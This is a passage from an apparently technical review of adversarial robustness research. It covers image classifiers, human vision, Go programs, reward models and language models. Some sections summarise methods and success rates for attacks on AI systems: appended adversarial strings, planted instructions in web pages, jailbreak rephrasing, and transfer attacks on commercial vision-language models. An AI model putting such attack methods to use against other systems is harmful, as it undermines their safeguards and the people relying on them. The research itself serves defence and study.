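The argument is that a region spread over so many dimensions comes close to every image. Salvatore and his co-authors work this out for a simple case, in which the region is a randomly placed ellipsoid with d dimensions. The expected squared distance from a random image to it is approximately

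(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. The first term is the distance along directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent, each of which contributes 1/6. The second is the distance that remains if the ellipsoid is too small to reach the image along its own directions. In their simulation for CIFAR-10, the squared distance fell from about 500 for ellipsoids with few dimensions to about 50 for those with all 3,072. A squared distance of 50 is still a distance of about 7, or 14 times the usual Euclidean limit of 0.5, so the simple case does not by itself explain imperceptible perturbations.

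They then compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks of varying robustness. The more robust a network was, the fewer dimensions its regions had and the farther they lay from random images. Even in the most robust networks, the regions had about 250 dimensions per class. In those networks, a few classes with the fewest dimensions (80 to 140) produced samples that people could recognise as a horse, a dog or a deer, but nearly all other samples looked like noise.

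CLIP, a model trained on a very large collection of images and text to match one with the other, gave similar results. For "a photo of a cat" at CIFAR-10 resolution, its region had about 2,650 dimensions. At full resolution the regions had more than 135,000, and a meaningless string of letters gave about as many as a real description. Training on far more data, with a different objective, did not bring the regions any closer to natural images. The comparison is flawed, though, because the researchers required a similarity score of 0.6 between image and text. Natural photographs usually reach only about 0.3, so the sampled regions exclude most real photographs of cats.

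The correlation across the 18 networks does not show that high dimension causes vulnerability. Each sample starts as random noise, which has all 3,072 dimensions, and the search stops as soon as the network is confident. A tiny change is enough to make a vulnerable network confident, so its samples remain almost pure noise and the measured dimension is high. Vulnerability could therefore cause the high measured dimension. The confidence threshold is also a problem. Robust networks are usually only 60 to 70% confident even about images they classify correctly, so requiring 90% confidence takes them into a more extreme region than it does a standard network. A more convincing test would reduce the dimension directly, without adversarial training, and check whether robustness improves.

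### What better generalisation would change

If networks are vulnerable because they use non-robust features, higher accuracy on ordinary test images will not make them robust, and may require them to use more such features. Less overfitting would remove bugs specific to one network, and an ensemble might outvote them, but neither would remove non-robust features that are useful to all networks. Better generalisation to shifted data is more promising, because the medical results suggest that some shifts make non-robust features unreliable. Requiring a network to stay accurate under such shifts would favour other features.

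In the task of Tsipras and colleagues, the most accurate classifier is fragile even with unlimited data. The results on gradient descent are more hopeful, because a robust network exists in the settings they cover. More examples with the same labels would not help training find it, but a different training method or more detailed labels could.

If superposition causes the vulnerability, it is unclear whether larger networks would be more robust. Extra units would reduce interference if the network used them to spread out the features it already had, but it might instead store more features with the same overlap. Gorton and Lewis expect that a network of a given size must give up some features to become robust. If Salvatore and his co-authors are right, better generalisation would help only by shrinking the confident regions to about as few dimensions as natural images have, and it had not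 done so in CLIP.

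## Whether human vision shows that robustness is possible

People recognise objects accurately, and the perturbations that fool standard networks seldom mislead them. Human vision is therefore the usual counterexample to the claim that accurate classifiers must be vulnerable. If brains can learn to see robustly, a network should be able to as well. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) note in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* that brains have served as an existence proof before. Long before machines could recognise objects, researchers expected that they would, because people can. If the brain turned out to be vulnerable too, they add, engineers should perhaps stop trying to make networks robust and instead design systems that stay secure even when they contain vulnerable networks.

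The argument holds only if human vision is robust, rather than just untested, and if its robustness comes from something that network training could reproduce.

### Perturbations made against standard networks

Elsayed and colleagues could not attack a brain directly, so they made each perturbation against ten networks at once. A perturbation that fools many networks is more likely to fool another system. A layer in front of some of the networks blurred the image roughly as the eye does. The 38 participants saw a photograph for 63 to 71 milliseconds, followed by flickering patterns that interrupted further processing, and chose between two answers such as "cat" and "dog". The perturbations changed pixel values by up to 32/255, four times the usual CIFAR-10 limit. As a control, the researchers turned the same perturbation upside down before adding it. The flipped perturbation had the same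 size and texture but changed the answers of two test networks on fewer than 1.5% of images.

People made more errors when the perturbation was the right way up. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports what appears to be the same experiment and puts the difference at 4 to 9 percentage points. When neither answer was correct, for example when a photograph of an aeroplane was perturbed towards "dog", participants chose the attacker's answer more often than chance.

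People were generally not fooled when they had unlimited time. Elsayed and colleagues offer two explanations. The brain may correct early errors through feedback connections, which their networks lacked. Alternatively, people with unlimited time may be just as vulnerable, but to perturbations that these networks cannot be used to generate.

Veerabadran and colleagues then removed the time limit and reduced the perturbations to between 2/255 and 16/255. In each of three experiments, about 390 people compared two altered versions of one photograph. In the most informative experiment, the photograph might show an omelette, with one version perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck", and participants had to say which looked more like a cat. At 2/255 they chose the version perturbed towards the class they were asked about on 52% of trials, where guessing gives 50%. The bias grew with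 the size of the perturbation and averaged 5 to 7 percentage points over all four sizes. Participants' answers changed systematically when the question was about trucks, so they were not simply picking the more distorted version.

A network that was not used to make the perturbations gave the answer they were designed to produce on 85.3% of trials at 2/255. This is a fairer comparison with people than most, because neither the people nor this network had been the direct target. People seem to respond to some of the same faint patterns as networks, which fits the idea that photographs contain useful non-robust features. But people give these patterns very little weight. When participants classified single images, they made few errors even at 16/255.

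Experiments with less subtle images have given mixed results. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) found that people could often predict the label a machine would give, even for images that looked like television static. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) attributed much of this agreement to educated guesses based on colour and on the few answers available. When they controlled for such factors, agreement dropped to near chance. The paired images of Veerabadran and colleagues are less open to this objection, because both versions come from the same photograph.

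### Perturbations made against robust networks

Perturbations made against adversarially trained networks affect people far more. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) showed images to 119 people online for 200 milliseconds each and asked which of nine kinds of animal each image contained. The images were photographs of 224 by 224 pixels, with perturbations of Euclidean length up to 30. At a length of 30, perturbations made against an adversarially trained network changed about 90% of people's answers, while those made against a standard network had almost no effect. When the researchers aimed for a particular animal, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% expected from guessing.

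Viewing times between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference, so haste does not explain this result. People also cope with random noise of the same length, so the amount of distortion alone does not explain it either. Fooling people still took perturbations about twice as large as fooling a second adversarially trained network did. These perturbations were also far larger than those the network under attack had learned to resist, since it had trained only against perturbations of length 3.

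Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022) tested whether neurons in a macaque's brain were sensitive to much smaller changes to images, in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*. They recorded from 21 sites in the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of the brain's object-recognition pathway. They had no gradients for the neurons, so they fitted an adversarially trained network to predict the neurons' responses and attacked that network. They then showed the monkey the resulting images, refitted the network to the new responses and repeated the cycle over six days.

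They measured how far a perturbation moved a site's firing rate, relative to how much the rate normally varied between photographs. On this scale, the neurons were about a tenth as sensitive as units in a standard network, but slightly more sensitive than units in two adversarially trained networks. Perturbations of length 1 already affected the neurons, although people trying to detect them were right only 51% of the time, about chance. At a length of about 4, on average, perturbed photographs from a site's least preferred category drove it as strongly as those from its favourite category.

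The neurons may be more sensitive than these measurements show. At length 1, the measured effect grew 2.7-fold between the second and sixth days as the fitted network improved, whereas the attacks on artificial units used exact gradients from the start. But a neuron's firing rate is not a judgement about what an image shows, and 21 sites are a tiny sample. Guo and colleagues suggest that either primate recognition is less robust than it looks, or the brain corrects the errors by combining many neurons or at a later stage. Correction across many neurons would be relevant to ensembles, because it would show that a system can give reliable answers even when each of its components is easily perturbed.

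### Attacked images that no longer fit their label

Elsayed and colleagues relied on people with unlimited time to check that the perturbations left the correct answer unchanged. That check fails if these people also change their answer, because we then can't tell whether the perturbation fooled them or turned the image into a picture of something else.

In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues replaced the goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple, using a change of length 19. The table compares this change with the other perturbations, for images of 224 by 224 pixels. The middle column shows how much each colour value would change, in steps of 1/255, if every value changed equally.

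| Euclidean length | Change per value | Effect or use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | Alters the firing of macaque neurons; people cannot reliably detect it |
| 4 | 2.6 | Makes a neuron respond to its least preferred category as to its favourite |
| 6.1 | 4 | Usual limit for attacks on robust ImageNet networks |
| 19 | 12.5 | Enough to replace a goldfinch with a pineapple |
| 30 | 19.7 | Changes about 90% of people's answers |
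| 48.7 | 32 | Causes extra errors in people who see the image only briefly |

The limit of 30 that Gaziv and colleagues used is therefore large enough to replace one object with another. Their adversarially trained network found efficient changes, since blending in part of another photograph at the same length had almost no effect. But if most people now see a dog, "dog" may be the right answer. The experiment shows that people's categories can lie close together in pixel space, but not whether people make the kind of mistake that standard networks make.

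A network can even be too robust. Tramèr and colleagues edited 50 MNIST digits by hand, changing each pixel by at most 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, and included them in a test with 40 people. For 88% of the edited digits, at least 70% of the people who judged the digit agreed on a new label. One network had been proven to keep the original, correct label for at least 87% of test digits under any such change. Its labels for the hand-edited digits differed from people's 88% of the time.

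This also happens at the usual CIFAR-10 limit of 8/255. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) attacked their best adversarially trained network with AutoAttack, and it misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the research team then labelled the attacked versions of those images, and on average they agreed with the original label for about 64% of them. Assuming people would label the other 7,371 attacked images correctly, their overall accuracy is 90.46%, close to the ceiling that the paper's scaling laws predict for networks.

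The researchers also had the AI model GPT-4 label the images. They counted an image as valid if at least two of the four judges gave the original label, or if one person did so with high confidence. This left 727 invalid images. In 39% of these, most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network. The rest showed no clear object.

The study shows that some attacked images no longer fit their label, so 100% is the wrong target for this benchmark, but it is too small to establish that the share is 10%. The three colleagues who took part are not a representative sample, and nobody checked the 7,371 images that people were assumed to get right. The participants' accuracy on the attacked images was also only about 25% lower than on the unaltered versions, so they must have misread roughly 11 to 15% of the unaltered ones. About a third of their errors may therefore have been unrelated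 to the attack. Bartoldson and colleagues add that their figures do not show how well people would do against attacks designed to fool them.

*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes similar cases on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. In one, people mistook a perturbed photograph of a house for a road.

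Changed labels account for only part of the gap between networks and people. Without the 727 invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49%, while the estimate for people rises to 96.46%. Changed labels also don't explain why standard networks fail, because perturbations made against those networks generally leave the object recognisable.

### Why human robustness remains untested

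Nobody can compute how a person's answer depends on each pixel, so every attack on human vision has been a transfer attack or something close to it. People's accuracy under such attacks is only an upper bound on their robust accuracy, as it is for network defences, and their robust accuracy may be much lower.

Adversarial examples transfer best between similar systems, and even robust networks differ a great deal from people. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) generated 1,008 images on which two adversarially trained ImageNet networks gave conflicting answers, and asked 60 people to choose between those answers. Each network agreed with people 48.6 to 51.3% of the time on the images that targeted it, no better than chance. The majority answer of the other participants matched a person's choice 85.0 to 86.8% of the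 time.

These were new images rather than slightly altered photographs, so the networks did not fail at the task they had trained for. More relevantly, the same networks agreed with people 64.6 to 72.0% of the time on images that targeted other networks. Much of the disagreement came from targeting one particular network. Nobody has targeted one particular person in this way, so individual people may have weaknesses that remain hidden, as Reznik and colleagues note.

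Evidence from brain recordings is mixed on how well adversarially trained networks model the brain. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard, ANN-based brain models* (2025) used human brain scans and found brain-like local coding in adversarially trained networks but not in standard ones. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) found that nine adversarially trained networks resembled one another but diverged from the macaque visual cortex. If the resemblance is only partial, attacks built on these networks will miss some human weaknesses.

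### What follows, and what would decide it

Human vision is good evidence that accurate vision need not share the particular failures of standard networks. But it does not show that higher accuracy will remove those failures, because people do not learn to see from labelled still photographs. Veerabadran and colleagues list several differences that might explain the gap: people learn from richer experience, use vision for many purposes, represent scenes in three dimensions and have many feedback connections in their brains. People also move their eyes, which some defences imitate. Richer data and more varied tasks might come with general progress in AI, but feedback connections would require a different design.

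People who think vulnerability is inherent can reply that human robustness is unproven and that primate neurons are surprisingly sensitive. If the macaque results carry over to perception, human vision may be no more robust to small perturbations than adversarially trained networks are. But none of these experiments produced a barely visible perturbation that reliably makes a person who has time to look misclassify an ordinary photograph while other people still see the original object.

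An experiment could look for this. Guo and colleagues suggest repeating their procedure with people's answers in place of neural responses. Over many sessions, researchers would fit a network to one observer's answers, attack the network, show the observer the resulting images and refit the network. Other people, with unlimited time, would check that each image still showed the original object, so that a changed picture was not mistaken for a fooled observer. For a fair comparison, researchers would run the same attack, with the same number of queries, on standard and adversarially trained networks.

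The main obstacle is the number of trials. The macaque experiment used about 100,000 samples to tune its model, whereas each participant in Elsayed and colleagues' experiment completed 140 to 950 trials. Better models of the brain could reduce the number of trials needed. *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* (2025) reports progress towards this, using subtle image changes to produce chosen patterns of activity in the primate visual cortex.

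If the observer's errors kept rising from round to round while the perturbations stayed small, human vision would no longer show that robustness is possible. If the errors levelled off near zero while standard networks failed under the same attack, the evidence that human vision is robust would be much stronger, though still weaker than a white-box test could provide.

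## Whether more capable models become more robust without being trained for it

Researchers can run white-box attacks on any network whose weights they have, though not on people, so they can test the central prediction of the view that networks are vulnerable because their generalisation is limited. If networks are vulnerable because they have learned their tasks badly, then under standard training they should become more robust as they grow larger, see more data and become more accurate. Networks have changed in all three of these ways since 2013.

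### Accurate image models that fail under attack

At the usual perturbation limits, higher accuracy on ordinary photographs has brought almost no robustness. The standard CIFAR-10 network that Salvatore et al. examined correctly classifies 94.78% of unaltered test images, but 0% of images attacked with a perturbation limit of 8/255. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya et al. (2025) note in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* that image classifiers have outperformed people on ImageNet for nearly a decade, yet imperceptible changes still fool them.

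However, these figures rule out a large improvement in robustness but not a small one, because a network that fails at 1/255 and a better one that does not fail until 4/255 both score 0% at 8/255.

Accuracy on shifted data is a fairer test of the prediction, and here the image-text model CLIP made an unusually large gain. When OpenAI introduced CLIP in 2021, it reported that CLIP and an older network, ResNet-101, each classified about 76% of ImageNet test photographs correctly. On ImageNet-A, a collection of unaltered photographs that networks tend to misread, ResNet-101 scored 2.7% and CLIP 77.1%. (The comparison flatters CLIP, because researchers had chosen photographs that a close relative of ResNet-101 got wrong.)

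This gain did not make CLIP robust. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) attacked LLaVA, an open model that answers questions about images by passing CLIP's output to a 7-billion-parameter language model. With unaltered images, its accuracy averaged 54.55% across four sets of questions. A white-box attack at 8/255 that aimed away from one correct answer reduced this to 12.48%, and a stronger attack that used several correct answers reduced it to 0%. They replaced CLIP with an encoder of the same size that had been trained on attacked images. Accuracy was 51.9% on unaltered images and 25.9% under the stronger attack, so the improvement came from the training rather than extra capacity.

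Models more than ten times as large also fail, even when the attack was designed for a different system. In *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) tested models on 200 photographs that other researchers had perturbed by up to 16/255 to mislead Google's Bard chatbot. Llama-3.2-Vision, with 90 billion parameters, classified 63.5% of the unaltered photographs correctly and 27.0% of the perturbed ones. Qwen-2.5-VL, with 72 billion, fell from 57.0% to 13.0%. A white-box attack on these models would presumably have lowered their accuracy further.

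### Recent commercial models

Attackers cannot see the weights of commercial models, so they rely on transfer, sometimes helped by the target's own replies. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, perturbed 100 images by up to 16/255 so that a model would describe a different, chosen scene. They counted an attack as successful if the model's description of the perturbed image was similar enough to its description of the chosen scene. They succeeded on 97% of images against GPT-5, 85% against Gemini-3.5-Flash and 70% against Claude Sonnet 4.6. Without querying the target beforehand, they still succeeded on 93%, 81% and 64%.

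Their threshold for similarity was fairly low. The descriptions contained all three keywords for the chosen scene in only 22%, 17% and 13% of cases. Most of the attacks therefore moved the description towards the chosen scene without fully replacing the original scene.

Larger models were not consistently safer in these tests. The attack succeeded against the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL on 53% of images and against the 7-billion version on 72%. Weaker defences may not explain all of this difference, because a model that describes images better will also describe the attacker's chosen scene better. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) avoids this problem by asking models only whether an image and a text match, after an attacker has altered both. On that task, success rates against the same two Qwen models differed by less than 2 percentage points under each of four attacks.

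The same paper gives the most encouraging comparison between model generations. One attack succeeded in 69.0% of cases against GPT-4.1 Nano and 68.6% against GPT-4.1 Mini, but in only 32.9% against GPT-5 Nano and 47.4% against GPT-5 Mini. The newer models were more robust, although the larger GPT-5 model did worse than the smaller one. These figures do not show whether the improvement came from greater capability or from a change in training, such as exposure to attacked images.

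### Language models from 14 million to 12 billion parameters

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) tested models of different sizes in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, a study from FAR.AI. To isolate the effect of size, they used ten models from the Pythia family, which have between 14 million and 12 billion parameters but differ in little else and learned from the same collection of text. They trained each model further on ordinary examples of six classification tasks, which included recognising spam, telling favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones, judging whether a reply is harmless, and deciding which of two words is longer.

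In the main tests, the attacker could add a short string of characters to the end of the text. Unlike a perturbation of a photograph, the string is easy to see, but it doesn't change the correct answer. Howe and colleagues counted only examples a model had classified correctly before the attack, so ordinary mistakes did not count as a lack of robustness.

Robustness improved with size on some tasks and not on others, and Gleave (2024), in *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?*, a talk about the study, called the overall picture "a mess". On film reviews, a gradient-based attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On word length, size made no difference. On spam, Gleave said the attack's success rate fell from about 90% to 10% over three orders of magnitude in size. The fall was not steady, as the attack did better against a model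 with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million.

Even the fall on spam is slow. Cutting attack success from 90% to 10% divides the odds of a successful attack by 81, or by about 4.3 for each tenfold increase in model size. If that rate continued and the attacker never tried harder, getting attack success down to 1% would take a model with roughly 500 billion parameters, and 0.1% would take about 20 trillion. The smallest model classified about 98% of unattacked emails correctly and the largest 99%, so ordinary accuracy barely reflected the difference in robustness.

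The 2025 version of the study added Qwen2.5, a more modern family that Howe and colleagues tested at sizes from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Larger models were somewhat more robust on film reviews and harmlessness, but not on spam. In a further test, which required models to refuse harmful requests, robustness rose steadily with size. However, these versions of Qwen2.5 had already received safety training, and Howe and colleagues attribute the trend to larger models learning more from such training. The result therefore does not show that size alone improves robustness.

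Other studies of language models also give conflicting results on whether larger models are more robust. Howe and colleagues cite an earlier study that found a weak tendency for larger models to resist human testers better, though it compared only three sizes. Zaremba and colleagues cite another in which models trained with more computing power were less robust to jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety rules).

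### What attack and defence cost

Attack success varied much more regularly with the attacker's compute than with model size. In nearly every setting, it rose smoothly as Howe and colleagues gave the attacker more compute. Against Pythia on the spam task, attacks reached a 50% success rate using, per example, about a millionth of the compute used in the model's original training. Larger Pythia models took more attack steps to fool than smaller ones, whereas Qwen2.5 models of different sizes took about the same number. Each step takes more compute on a larger model, so attacking one takes more compute in either case, but so do training and running it.

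Adversarial training improved robustness far more than increasing model size did. Howe and colleagues trained models in rounds, each with new attacks on the current model. On several tasks, five rounds cut attack success from over 90% to under 20%, and more rounds brought it below 5%. On spam, adversarial training that used only 0.001% as much computing power as the original training cut attack success from 50% to below 10%. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness but more computing power overall, since each round used more.

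Attackers still had the advantage. In his 2024 talk, Gleave said that when a defender doubles the compute used for adversarial training, the attacker must also double its compute, but that the defender starts out needing orders of magnitude more. The 2025 version of the study is less favourable to defenders. For every model size, when the defender doubled its compute, the attacker could keep a 2% success rate without doubling its own. The comparison is a little unfair to the defender, who trains the model once, while the attacker needs compute for every input.

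Increasing model size slowly shifted this balance towards the defender. Howe and colleagues suggest that if the shift continued, attacking a large enough model would eventually take more compute than defending it. That projection extends well beyond the sizes they tested, and because it applies to models with adversarial training, it doesn't support the idea that capable models will become robust without being trained for it.

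Size also affected how well adversarial training carried over to new attacks. Training against the strong gradient-based attack protected models of all sizes from a weaker attack of a different design. When the attacker inserted the string near the end of the text instead of at the very end, larger models kept most of their robustness, while small ones improved slowly or stopped improving. No model of any size reliably resisted strings placed at the beginning. Training on random strings, by contrast, helped small models against the gradient-based attack more than it helped large ones.

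### Larger reward models

The reader who replied to FAR.AI's essay expected larger reward models to need fewer human corrections, which suggests they should be harder to exploit. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) tested this on three sizes of Skywork-Reward-V2, a strong reward model trained on 26 million comparisons between answers. As far as the researchers know, it had no adversarial training.

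For each of 100 prompts, they started with one good answer and three worse ones, and edited the worse ones for up to 512 rounds, trying to make the model score them above the good one. In a separate test, they inserted an unrelated sentence into the good answer and checked whether its score rose, which it should not. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

| Parameters | Character and word edits | Gradient-guided swaps | Plausible word swaps | Inserted sentence |
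|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 86.0 | 86.3 | 95.0 | 0.46 |
| 3 billion | 57.3 | 68.3 | 89.7 | 0.56 |
| 8 billion | 84.0 | 88.0 | 93.7 | 2.01 |

The middle model resisted edits best, and inserted sentences worked better on larger models. With only three models, a single odd training run could produce this pattern, and the largest was built on a different generation of the Llama language model. The table shows that larger reward models are not reliably more robust, but it isn't enough to show that size makes them less robust. It also doesn't fully answer the reader, who was thinking of reward models that people keep correcting while an attacker exploits them.

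Adversarial training helped reward models too. Tamber and colleagues trained their own 3-billion-parameter reward model against several kinds of attack at once, which cut the success rate of character and word edits from 93.3% to 62.7%. Training against one kind of attack often did little against others. In a model that ranks search results, training on character and word edits cut the success rate of those edits from 94.2% to 75.6%, but the success rate of inserted sentences rose slightly, from 21.1% to 23.0%.

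### Superhuman Go programs

KataGo plays Go at a superhuman level and still loses to FAR.AI's adversary, so the attack's success can't be explained by generally weak play. Users can also make KataGo stronger without retraining it by raising the number of visits, which is roughly the number of positions it examines when it searches ahead before each move. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports that the adversary won all 1,048 games against KataGo with no search, 95.7% of games at 4,096 visits, and 72% at 10 million visits. (For the first two results, KataGo had a patch against an earlier and simpler exploit.) The paper estimates that KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans at 4,096 visits. More search therefore made KataGo more robust, but increasing visits about 2,400-fold, from 4,096 to 10 million, reduced the adversary's win rate by only about a quarter.

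KataGo's developers responded with adversarial training. From December 2022, they used positions based on the exploit to start a small share of its practice games, at first 0.08% and later a few tenths of a percent. The resulting networks defended well against the original adversary. But after FAR.AI's researchers trained that adversary further, it won 47% of games against a May 2023 network that used 4,096 visits.

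Tseng and colleagues tested this defence and two others in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024). They report that a new adversary won 91% of games against the strongest KataGo network of December 2023, which searched with 512 visits. The adversary used a different exploit, in which KataGo repeatedly gives away two stones. This exploit worked less well when KataGo searched more. The other two defences were repeated rounds of training against newly built adversaries and a switch to a vision transformer, a different network design. Newly trained adversaries beat both. A human expert could also reproduce the attacks, so they do not depend on a machine's precision.

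These results are strong evidence that superhuman average performance can coexist with severe weaknesses. They are also surprising because KataGo trains by playing against itself, so it always faces an opponent that is trying to win, although that opponent has the same weaknesses. Go is only a partial analogy for image recognition because the adversary can play any legal move and does not have to stay close to an ordinary game.

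### More time to reason

Some language models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and letting them reason for longer generally improves their answers. Zaremba and colleagues, at OpenAI, tested whether longer reasoning also makes them more robust. They varied how much o1-preview and o1-mini reasoned, without training the models on the attacks or telling them what kind of attack to expect.

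On tasks with a clear right answer, more reasoning made the models much more robust. In one set of tests, the models solved arithmetic and other mathematics problems while an attacker controlled a passage they had been told to ignore. For any fixed amount of attacker effort, the attacker's success rate fell towards zero as reasoning increased. In some cases it rose at first, apparently because a model with very little time to reason could not carry out the attacker's more complicated requests. The success rate also fell to zero in most settings when the attacker planted instructions in a web page the model was reading.

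More reasoning did not help on every task. An automated attacker that rephrased requests for harmful information succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this more to ambiguity than to a lack of robustness, since many of the rephrased requests no longer clearly broke the rules. White-box attacks that controlled part of the model's internal input succeeded nearly every time when the researchers placed no limit on them, but reasoning helped when the attacks were limited. Attempts to make the model reason less worked much better on o1-mini than on o1-preview.

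Forty human testers then attacked o1-preview without knowing how much reasoning it was using.

| Measure | Level 1 (least reasoning) | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 (most reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per successful attack | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Success of prompts found at other levels (%) | 36 | 30 | 21 | 20 | 19 |

The testers needed about twice as many attempts at the highest level as at the lowest, but the number barely changed between levels 2 and 4. This is a real gain, though it would only delay a determined attacker.

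More reasoning helped least with images. McDonald and colleagues report that it lowered the success rate of photographs perturbed to mislead Bard from 46% to 39% against an OpenAI model, and that the rate then levelled off. The model's accuracy on the unaltered photographs also rose, so it may have become better at recognising objects in general.

McDonald and colleagues suspected that reasoning helps only if a model can still make sense of the attacked input. They asked five models to classify the same photographs with and without step-by-step reasoning. The table shows how many percentage points reasoning added to accuracy.

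| Model | Adversarial training | Gain on unaltered images | Gain on perturbed images |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | None | 12.5 | 6.5 |
| LLaVA with FARE encoder | Light | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Delta2-LLaVA | Extensive | 10.5 | 11.0 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision, 90 billion | None known | 5.0 | 0.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-VL, 72 billion | None known | 10.5 | 5.0 |

In the two models with adversarial training, reasoning helped as much on perturbed images as on unaltered ones. In the other three, perturbations removed about half the benefit or more. McDonald and colleagues also found that InternVL 3.5, a 20-billion-parameter reasoning model, gained much robustness from longer reasoning only after they had trained its image encoder against attacks. With only 200 photographs, the exact differences between models are uncertain, but the pattern suggests that reasoning adds to robustness a model already has.

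A newer comparison found a similar result. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's attack, which was made without querying the target model, succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 64% of images, and on 60% when Claude used extended reasoning. With 100 images per test, that difference could easily be due to chance.

In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) found that longer reasoning made smaller open models more robust, as it had with OpenAI's models. But when the intermediate reasoning steps were accessible, longer reasoning consistently made the models less robust.

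### What a convincing trend would look like

As with KataGo, anyone who expects capability to bring robustness can explain each of these failures by saying that the model wasn't capable enough. To make the view testable, its supporters would have to say in advance how fast robustness should improve.

For images, they could predict how the smallest successful perturbation grows, rather than robust accuracy at 8/255, which stays at zero until networks have improved a great deal. Suppose that a standard network typically fails at 1/255, and that each tenfold increase in training data doubles the perturbation it can withstand. Reaching 8/255 would then take three doublings, or a thousand times as much data. A trend that steep would support the view. If each doubling instead took a thousand times as much data, robustness would still improve, but reaching 8/255 would take a billion times as much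 data, which is impractical.

A test of whether capability alone makes models more robust would need models that had standard training at every stage. This rules out most commercial models, because their developers usually train them to resist misuse and rarely publish the details. The models should also come from one family, so that they differ only in size or data. The Pythia models meet both conditions, and their results on film reviews are the best evidence so far that size alone can help. The same improvement would have to appear on most tasks, including the spam and word-length tasks, to show that the effect is general.

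Researchers would also have to keep strengthening the attack until it stopped finding new errors. After Tamber and colleagues trained a search model against character and word edits, a modest search for such edits succeeded only 9% of the time, but a more thorough search succeeded 78% of the time. A trend measured with a fixed attack might show only that larger models take longer to break. That would still be useful if the resources an attacker needed grew faster than those a defender needed, but in FAR.AI's experiments the attacker's grew more slowly at every model size, even with adversarial training.

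## How far adversarial training has come, and what limits it

Adversarial training has made image networks much more robust, whereas greater size and accuracy alone have not. In *MeanSparse*, Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024) report results for a small CIFAR-10 network under standard and adversarial training. With standard training, it classified 94.36% of unaltered test images correctly, but only 49.09% under attack at 1/255 and 0.07% at 3/255. With adversarial training, it classified 84.59% of unaltered images correctly, and its accuracy did not fall to 49% until the perturbations reached 8/255. Adversarial training therefore lowered clean accuracy by about ten percentage points but let the network withstand perturbations about eight times as large.

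### From 47% to 75% on CIFAR-10

In 2018, Schmidt and colleagues adversarially trained a network on the standard training set of 50,000 photographs, and it reached a robust accuracy of 47% at 8/255. Mądry's laboratory released a network that does only slightly better, with a robust accuracy of 51.0% when Scionis and colleagues tested it with AutoAttack on a sample of 1,000 test images.

The first large gain came from training on more images. RobustBench lists 59.53% for a 2019 network that also learned from unlabelled photographs. Researchers then turned to diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into realistic pictures and can produce as many training images as computing power allows. In 2023, Wang and co-workers used a better diffusion model than earlier studies and reached 70.69% with a WideResNet, a convolutional design with wide layers that most CIFAR-10 defences use. Peng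 and co-workers then modified that design and reached 71.07%.

Wu, Song and colleagues, in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025), measured how much the generated images contribute by training the same vision transformer on different mixtures of photographs and generated images, keeping everything else fixed. Its accuracy against a 40-step PGD attack was 56.85% with photographs alone, 73.77% with nine generated images for every photograph, and 73.56% with generated images alone. Clean accuracy rose from 77.16% with photographs alone to 94.40% with the nine-to-one mixture. A WideResNet would probably gain less, because transformers need more data to avoid overfitting.

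Bartoldson and colleagues raised the record to 73.71% in 2024, partly by using computation more efficiently. They calculated that Wang's network was too large for the amount of data it had trained on. A network with 79 million parameters instead of 267 million, trained on more images with the same total computation, reached 71.59%. The other two points came from more computation, with a network of 366 million parameters that processed 300 million different images, or 500 million counting repeats.

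Amini and colleagues then added a step to that network without retraining it. Inside the network, each channel (a set of units that respond to the same pattern at different places in the image) has an average value μ and a standard deviation σ over the training set. Their method replaces a value a by

μ if |a − μ| ≤ ασ, and leaves it as a otherwise

where α sets how wide a band to flatten. The idea is that small variations around the average carry little information about the label but give an attacker something to exploit. Robust accuracy rose to 75.28%, while clean accuracy barely changed.

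| Network | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schmidt et al., 2018 | about 87 | 47 | Adversarial training on photographs |
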